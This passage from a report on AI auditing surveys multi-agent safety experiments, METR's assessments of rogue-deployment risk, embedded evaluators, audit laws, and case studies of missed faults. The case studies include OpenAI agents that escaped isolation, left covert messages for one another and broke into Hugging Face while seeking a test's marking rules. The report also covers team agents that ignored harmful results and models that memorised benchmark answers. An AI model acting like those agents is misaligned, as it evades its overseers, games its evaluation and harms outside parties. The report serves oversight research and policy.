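### When every agent leaves it to the team

Auditors can neglect a check even if they have no client to please. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The agents were building software, not auditing it, but they had to decide whether to check that the finished product was safe.

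One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. The other task was to write a news recommender that would attract many views while avoiding misinformation, and again no program could meet both targets. In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders.

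Single agents generally chose more safety than teams did. On the sepsis task, a team of Mythos Preview agents caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single one, the largest gap of the five models. On the recommender task, the same model had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result from a single agent therefore didn't predict how a team would behave.

The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

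| Change | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Written safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Group chat didn't reliably help. On the sepsis task, it improved Mythos Preview's score by 54 points but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help either, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap on the sepsis task. Naming one coder as responsible did close it on average, but made almost no difference to the recommender unless the team also had a safety document.

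Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. Teams did these things less often than single agents, and when their agents did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, excuse it or leave it to someone else. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues caution that these shares aren't proof of cause, because they did not assign the behaviours at random.

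The agents mostly kept to the modules the manager had given them, and nobody had the job of testing the whole. They had no money at stake, so this was not quite the volunteer's dilemma, in which each member hopes to save the cost of looking. Auditors could leave the same gap if one examined the training data, another the model and a third the company's governance, but no one tested how the complete system behaved. Paying each of them more for their own part wouldn't fill that gap.

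A named lead may not work as well in an AI audit. All the agents were Claude models, and human auditors may respond differently. The sepsis lead could find the problem by running a finished program on patients with known diagnoses, but no such test reveals a hidden objective. The lead also had permission to change any file, while an outside auditor can usually only report a fault and press the developer to fix it.

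A lead with power over the other auditors would also undermine their independence. It may be enough to give one auditor access to the whole system and responsibility for testing all of it, and to let the others search where they like and publish what they find. In a further experiment, in which teams wrote consulting proposals, the researchers placed an ethics lead outside the ordinary chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals then scored higher on ethics than a single agent's.

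## Observation: auditors inside AI companies and audits required by law

During 2026 the largest AI developers let outside evaluators examine unreleased models and confidential records. These arrangements show what access the evaluators got, what they published and what they left out. The companies set or negotiated the terms themselves, so unlike the randomised trial in Gujarat, the arrangements don't show what different terms would have achieved.

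### One assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, got the company's approval for any confidential details METR wanted to disclose, and then wrote the public report.

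METR sorted its evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three needed to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

The assessment covered each company's use of AI as a whole instead of one model about to go on sale. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, or never release it, and an audit tied to releases would miss that use.

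METR designed the exercise to be repeated, but not at short intervals. The assessment period ended on 16 March, the report came out on 19 May, and METR tentatively planned the next round for late 2026. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so by its own forecast the reassuring half of its conclusion would soon be out of date.

The companies had no right to veto the public report, which METR calls an improvement on some of its earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could leave without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. If ten companies joined such an exercise and two with serious faults left, the published report would describe eight sound companies, and readers would have no reason to suspect the other two.

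Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential information about themselves. METR noted redactions in the report only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omits some supporting details without a note.

METR says that its work depends on good relationships with the companies and that this affected the report. It was one reason for offering the silent exit, and it made METR slower to contest redactions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, although a public comparison might have pushed the one with the weakest safeguards to improve them.

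METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these concessions looks small. But METR takes no money from AI companies, so the concessions are direct evidence that needing access can put some of the same pressure on an auditor as needing fees.

### Who works inside Anthropic, and who pays

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced in September that the consulting firm Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this kind of work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard testing of the models. Access comparable to an employee's lets the evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release and talk to staff directly.

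Four weeks later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had also begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet. Accenture also has more people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than any other customer, so the two companies have other business to protect.

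METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses money from AI companies and from donors who work for frontier developers. But it uses large amounts of free computing on the companies' models, for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR's *Updates* lists commitments of about $71 million from donors in the six months to August 2026. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year.

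On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they evaluate. By Stanciuc's description, Accenture doesn't meet this condition.

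Accenture's annual revenue is around $70 billion, so it could afford to lose Anthropic as a client, whereas a small specialist firm might not survive. Anthropic also values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI, which comes from installing AI systems for them. But that work gives Accenture a reason to hope that its evaluators find nothing seriously wrong with Claude. Even though the firm is large enough to withstand losing one evaluation contract, a bad finding could still damage the rest of its AI business.

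### The case for embedding

Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. An embedded evaluator can check whether test results match records of ordinary work inside the company.

Some systems also can't be tested from outside. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI for three weeks and also found new vulnerabilities. Neither exercise shows how many weaknesses remained. An auditor with black-box access to the model could not have tried these attacks, because customers can't query a company's internal monitoring system.

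A developer may want to show that a model did not learn to scheme during training, but the evidence would reveal how it trains its models. Apollo Research argues that a third party could inspect the evidence and publish only the conclusion. Apollo concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider can learn, but it expects outsiders to contribute expertise in how scheming emerges, which no developer needs to build a product. One organisation could develop that expertise and use it at several companies, as long as outside assessment becomes normal practice rather than a favour from one cooperative developer.

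Pooling expertise has a drawback that Apollo's argument leaves out. If one organisation examines every developer with the same methods, it is likely to miss the same problems at all of them. Four separate teams, one per company, would each know less, but they would be less likely to overlook the same kind of scheming at all four companies. METR's assessment had this weakness because a single auditor examined all four participants.

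### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave them free tokens but no payment.

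In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the estimates as multiples of the earlier rate.

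| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but says this is substantially uncertain.

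An outsider who read only this table might estimate a figure well below 2. METR saw more evidence, but Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, saying this was confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

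Redaction does less harm when the hidden evidence clearly supports one conclusion, because readers then have to trust only that the auditor is honest. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence here had several plausible interpretations, and both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore also have to trust METR's judgement, and nobody outside the two organisations can interpret the hidden evidence for themselves.

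The same access let METR check a claim in Anthropic's public risk report from August, that AI was speeding up the company's research considerably but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

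In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public sentence wasn't false by the company's own estimate, so an auditor checking it only against that estimate would have passed it. METR objected to the impression the sentence gave, a problem that only someone who had read both versions could notice.

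It was the second time in six months that METR had found fault with Anthropic's reasoning on this subject. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the equivalent section of the company's February report, found significant problems with the rigour of the analysis, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. This is some evidence for repeating audits, since an auditor who left after the May review would not have seen the August report's private figures.

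### How much should evaluators publish?

Redaction rights have varied between METR projects. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new approach to evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

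| METR's work | What METR saw | The company's rights | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and confidential information from four companies | Redact or anonymise its own information, or leave silently | Some details removed, none that METR considered important unless it said so |
| Review of misalignment risks, 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part of it | No redactions |
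| Assessment of acceleration, 5 November | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

The company had the most power over the October review, yet that review was published in full. The deepest investigation had the most redacted. Three projects are too few to establish a pattern, but there is an obvious reason to expect one, since an auditor who sees more secrets has more to redact. Better access may therefore improve the auditor's conclusions while making them harder for readers to check.

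Apollo's proposal accepts this, since its third party would publish only a conclusion. By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. She thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. If the evidence were published, other companies could copy what works, scientists with no stake in the industry could join the argument, and readers could tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly.

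Cotra's last point applies directly to multi-party auditing. Readers can't spot a careless auditor from a conclusion published without evidence. If five auditors report only that they found no problems, readers can't tell whether each one investigated or all five relied on the same document. Apollo's approach is more practical where the evidence would help competitors or attackers, but it requires readers to trust the auditor, and METR's own account of its working relationships shows why some will hesitate.

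The open letter takes a middle position. It would let companies redact findings for a limited time to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Anthropic's contract with METR was broader and covered any non-public information, but Anthropic might have been able to justify the same redactions under the letter's terms as protecting its intellectual property. A company could therefore follow the letter and still keep the most informative evidence from the public.

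Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress demand the full version. Another option is to give a second auditor the same access and let it publish whether it interprets the redacted evidence the same way. The company would not have to reveal anything more to the public, and the second audit would test the part of METR's work that outsiders currently have to take on trust.

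### Independence, staffing and access that companies can withdraw

Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One reason to doubt it is that the evaluations depend on the company's consent. Anthropic chose the evaluators and agreed on the terms, and nothing it has announced would stop it from choosing others next year.

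Expelling an evaluator after such a public welcome would at least embarrass the company, and more so if other evaluators stayed and could report it. The open letter calls for firmer protections. Companies would shield evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding would continue after an unflattering report. Evaluators could also speak directly to the company's board, which would help if the staff they work with every day wanted to bury a finding.

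Staffing is a more practical limit. METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks to study one question at one company. If five auditors each kept a team of that size permanently at each of six companies, they would need 75 people. Covering four such questions would take 300, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the whole field has only a few hundred full-time staff. Accenture's investment could therefore be valuable even to people who doubt Accenture's independence, if some of the people it trains go on to work for other auditors.

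Adding auditors also gives attackers more organisations to target. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

Doubts about auditors' independence are not only about money. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators as potentially biased because of their close ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Auditors with a shared background can also share blind spots, even if they are all honest. Accenture's staff have a different professional background, which is a reason to include a firm like it alongside METR, though a firm without Accenture's commercial ties would offer the same benefit at less risk.

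### What companies do with the findings

An audit reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, traced what happened after 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could count as safety hazards under developers' own published frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

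For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response by the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company said publicly that it was responding to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

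The 86% may include faults that companies fixed, because a company that quietly fixed a fault, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded. Companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about a security weakness. Still, outsiders can confirm a response to only about one significant finding in seven, so an auditor who wants to know whether a fault still exists may have to test for it again.

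The timing of a fix doesn't show whether an evaluator prompted it. Suppose a company adds a safeguard a week after an outside report but cites only its own tests. The report may have led to the change, or the company may already have been planning it.

Slow responses also cancel much of the benefit of frequent audits. In the earlier example, moving from yearly to weekly audits cut the average life of a visible fault from 26 weeks to half a week, assuming the auditee fixed it at once. If repairs take 26 weeks, the average life falls only from 52 weeks to 26.5. If the auditee never repairs the fault, more frequent audits do not shorten its life.

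The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. AI evaluators can ask for these, but only a law or a binding contract can require a company to provide them.

### Promises and laws

On 29 September 2026 a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes one of them as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Its description includes no deadline, minimum number of auditors or standard for their work. If the pledge requires nothing more, a company that already has evaluators may need to do very little.

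California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is binding, but it requires disclosure rather than audits. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

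Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

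In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit summaries from only 18, or about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that its tool is exempt, or is breaking the law.

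The city department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. If all 17 were real and included the one the department found, the department had missed 94% of them.

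This is one of the few real cases in which a second party repeated an AI-related check on the same subjects and published both results. Neither party had privileged access to the hiring tools. The second reviewers did better mostly by looking harder, which suggests that the department's problem was effort or method rather than a shared blind spot. The case also shows that an annual audit requirement needs someone to check whether the audits take place.

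The European Union's Digital Services Act has stricter rules about what follows an audit. Very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and it covers how they manage risks from their recommendation algorithms. An auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the auditor's opinion is less than positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will act on the recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. A rule like this for frontier AI would produce the public record that the Belfer researchers mostly failed to find. It would not solve the problem of payment, because platforms under the Act still choose and pay their auditors.

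Compulsory audits can also give false comfort. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system could overlook the most important sources of risk and protect AI companies more than the public.

### Which arrangements are both continuous and multi-party?

| Arrangement | How often auditors check | Auditors per system |
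|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | One month, with a second round planned for late 2026 | One |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Potentially throughout training and use | At least three organisations, with partly different tasks |
| White House accord, as Anthropic describes it | Not specified | Not specified |
| California's SB 53 | No outside audit required | None required |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly | One required |
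| EU Digital Services Act | At least yearly | One required |

Only the arrangement at Anthropic could combine continuous auditing with several independent auditors. Employee-like access would let evaluators follow a model from training into use, and METR, SecureBio and Accenture don't answer to one another. In these respects, the arrangement resembles the third of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels. That level also requires auditors to be funded by someone other than the company, as METR is and Accenture isn't, and to stay for several years, which none of the three has had time to do yet.

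METR has published frequent but not continuous reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Five appeared between October 2025 and November 2026, 16 to 165 days apart. Most of them examined what Anthropic had written about its systems, and the October review used nothing else. A fault that Anthropic had not noticed, and so had not written about, could have gone undetected in all five.

Having three auditors inside Anthropic doesn't guarantee that more than one of them looks for any given fault. SecureBio specialises in biological risks, and METR has concentrated on whether AI agents could escape human control. If each auditor keeps to its own field, each field has only one auditor. Accenture's assignment includes alignment assessments and tests of safeguards, so it overlaps most with METR's.

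That overlap could be useful if the two teams investigated some of the same questions separately and then compared their findings. The open letter asks companies to let evaluators publish where they disagree with one another and with the company's own staff. Anthropic could also plant the same faults for both teams and count how many both miss. This would be the first measurement of shared error among auditors working inside the company.

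## Case reports: faults that many checkers missed

Case reports can show how a whole group of checkers came to miss the same fault. The four cases here can't show how often checking fails, because they leave out similar faults that checkers caught and missed faults that nobody has found.

| Case | Who was checking | What they had in common | What or who exposed the fault | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
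| Ratings of mortgage securities | Three main rating agencies | Similar data and models, same paying clients | Borrowers defaulting | More than two years |
| LAION-5B, a public image dataset | Anyone who wished to | No safe, legal way to look for the worst images | A Stanford researcher, with child-protection experts | 21 months |
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | AI developers and outside evaluators | The same problems and marking | OpenAI, which had published the test | 18 months |
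| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Several teams at OpenAI | Same employer, no full picture | Hugging Face, the victim | About ten weeks |

### Credit ratings before 2008

In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans and sold investors the right to the repayments. They divided each bundle into layers called tranches. Investors in the top tranche were paid first, so they would lose money only if very many borrowers defaulted. Banks also repackaged lower tranches into new securities, called collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), and divided those in the same way.

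Investors in mortgage securities relied on ratings from Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, and the banks selling the securities paid for those ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, an official US inquiry, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA, its top grade, in 2006 were later downgraded.

Part of the failure came from assumptions that the agencies shared. A top tranche is safe if defaults are mostly unrelated, but not if falling house prices make borrowers default together nationwide. Recent American data contained no large nationwide fall in prices. In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) fitted a statistical model to older loans and found that it increasingly underestimated defaults on newer ones. As lenders sold more of their loans, they had less reason to collect information about borrowers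 that didn't appear in the data. No bank was paying for these predictions, so an honest agency using similar data could have made the same mistake.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) isolates the effect of payment by comparing S&P's ratings with Moody's before and after 1974, when S&P began charging bond issuers, a few years after Moody's did. While investors still paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After the change, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit. The study covered ordinary bonds, so it doesn't show how much payment mattered for mortgage securities thirty years later.

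In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) examined 916 CDOs and compared the share of each that one leading agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's own model supported. The agency often adjusted the share upward, especially when the model supported a small one. CDOs that received larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. A faulty model can't explain these adjustments, because the agency was departing from its model.

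A second agency's rating didn't reliably help. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) found that AAA tranches of CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. An agency tended to adjust its ratings upwards when its competitor's assumptions were more lenient. But in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found that tranches rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. They suspected that banks had shopped around for the most favourable agency. The two studies measured different outcomes, but both are consistent with the idea that ratings were weaker because banks could choose their agencies.

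None of this research measures how much of the failure was due to the models and how much to payment. The two causes may have reinforced each other, since an agency that is unsure of its model can more easily justify a generous adjustment. If the banks hadn't been the ones paying, the agencies would have had one less reason to make those adjustments, but they would still have lacked the missing data.

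### LAION-5B

The people who checked the LAION-5B dataset had no client to please. LAION, a German non-profit, released it in March 2022 as a set of about 5.85 billion links to web images, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Anybody could download and inspect it. Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave an award to the paper describing it.

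Researchers had already warned about its smaller predecessor, LAION-400M. Within about two months of that dataset's release in August 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe reported in *Multimodal datasets* that it contained pornography, images of rape, and racist and sexist stereotypes. LAION labelled images in the larger dataset that an automated classifier rated as likely to be unsafe, but left them in. In 2023 Birhane and colleagues compared samples of the two datasets and found that hateful content was more common in the larger one's captions.

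In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. He had found that a dataset LAION released 21 months earlier contained 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of them.

Having many possible checkers made little difference because ordinary inspection was so unlikely to find the suspected entries. They made up about one in 1.8 million, although the true share was probably higher. Someone who looked at 10,000 random images would have had roughly a one in 180 chance of seeing one. Looking at every image for one second would have taken 185 years.

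A deliberate search was also legally risky, since possessing such images is a crime in many countries, even for a researcher. Thiel used LAION's own safety scores to narrow the search, then compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material. Child-protection organisations keep the lists of known fingerprints, restrict access to them, and checked suspected images that Thiel could not lawfully examine himself. Most people who downloaded the dataset missed the images because they lacked the tools and authority to do these checks, and a thousand more volunteers in the same position would have missed them too.

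Matching fingerprints finds only images that someone has already identified, so Thiel also used classifiers and searched for images similar to confirmed ones. An unknown number of others could not be found because their links were dead.

LAION withdrew the dataset when the findings came out. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after working with child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outsiders had confirmed. LAION could not clean copies that other people had already downloaded, or undo the training of models that had used them. Checking the dataset with the same specialists before release would have avoided both problems.

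### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified unusually carefully before releasing it. The benchmark measures whether an AI model can fix real faults in software. The model gets a description of a fault and the surrounding code, and passes if its repair satisfies automatic tests that it can't see. An earlier version, SWE-bench, included vague descriptions and tests that rejected good repairs, so OpenAI had three software developers review each of 1,699 problems from it and published the 500 best in August 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 developers took part.

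AI companies reported their scores on the coding test SWE-bench Verified at almost every major release, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the test independently. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* advised everyone to stop using it.

OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required the repair to be written in a particular way. One required a function with a specific name that wasn't in the description, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail. Another 26 had tests for features that weren't in the description, and the remaining seven had other flaws.

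The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test, because OpenAI picked problems that a model had struggled with. But 82 flawed problems put the error rate for all 500 at no less than 16.4%, above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had previously estimated. The original reviewers had read and approved all of these problems. Unlike them, the later team knew that a capable model had repeatedly failed these problems, which is a reason to suspect the questions.

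The other fault was that some of the answers were in the models' training data, because the problems came from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some problems. The Google model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, had solved 31 problems that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning drew on memorized release notes for a feature that the hidden tests required.

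The two faults push scores in opposite directions. Suppose a model that has never seen the answers writes a good repair for 90% of the problems, but the tests reject everything it submits for the 82 flawed ones. It will score about 75%. If ten organisations evaluate the model this way, they will all get about 75%, and their agreement will seem to confirm the score. A model that has memorised what the flawed tests require can score higher without being better at programming.

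Epoch AI ran the benchmark with its own staff, computers and procedure, but it marked each repair with the same tests as everyone else, so it wasn't independent of the developers in what it counted as a correct answer. It excluded 16 problems that didn't work reliably on its computers, cut off internet access and deleted the later history of the code so that models couldn't look up the repair. These precautions prevent cheating during a run, but they don't remove answers that a model learned in training. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

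If five evaluators had each written their own programming problems, they would have agreed less closely, and the disagreement could have exposed the fault much sooner.

OpenAI recommended another public test, SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers. If every developer and evaluator switches to it, any flaw in the test will again affect all their results. OpenAI also has an interest in which test becomes standard, because it competes on the scores.

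### The attack on Hugging Face

Flawed problems also contributed to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. To prove success, an agent has to retrieve a hidden code. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the test's tasks can't be done in the intended way.

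The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of those with impossible tasks found ways to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system and to get onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for information about how the test was marked. Many could already work out the hidden code, but wrongly believed that the marking would also check how they had obtained it.

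OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates in the table. The 27 June entry comes from Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first known message for others |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
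| 27 June | Another team finds related evidence after an automatic warning |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, and later rebuilds the affected system |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
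| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |

Different teams at OpenAI saw different parts of the evidence, and the people handling the July outage didn't know the significance of what others had seen in May. The rebuild wiped the first message board, but testing resumed and the agents made another one within days. OpenAI had software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but hadn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but OpenAI improved its monitoring while investigating the incident, so that version had the benefit of hindsight.

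Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days, with the help of AI that sifts security records. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that when staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the safeguards of several separate providers blocked them, because the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, to work through more than 17,000 recorded events.

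### Why testing the finished model would not have helped

The main model behind the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release audit would not have included it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues more broadly that the incident arose much earlier in development than outside testing usually begins. The dates support this, though Apollo has an interest in the argument because it is working towards becoming an embedded evaluator itself.

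Even an audit of the same model in its customer-facing form might have found nothing. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models had the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. If a model did this in one run in 100 under the original conditions, an auditor who tested the customer version 1,000 times would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it at least once. An auditor testing one isolated agent at a time would also have missed how agents adopted one another's goals.

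GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* therefore recommends continuous assessments that cover how companies monitor and restrict their internal agents. It also calls for clear ways to escalate concerns, which this case suggests matter as much as access. OpenAI's own employees saw warning signs in May, but the warning did not reach anyone who could stop the tests. An outsider with the same access would have achieved little more if their warning had not reached such a person either.

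### The outside investigation

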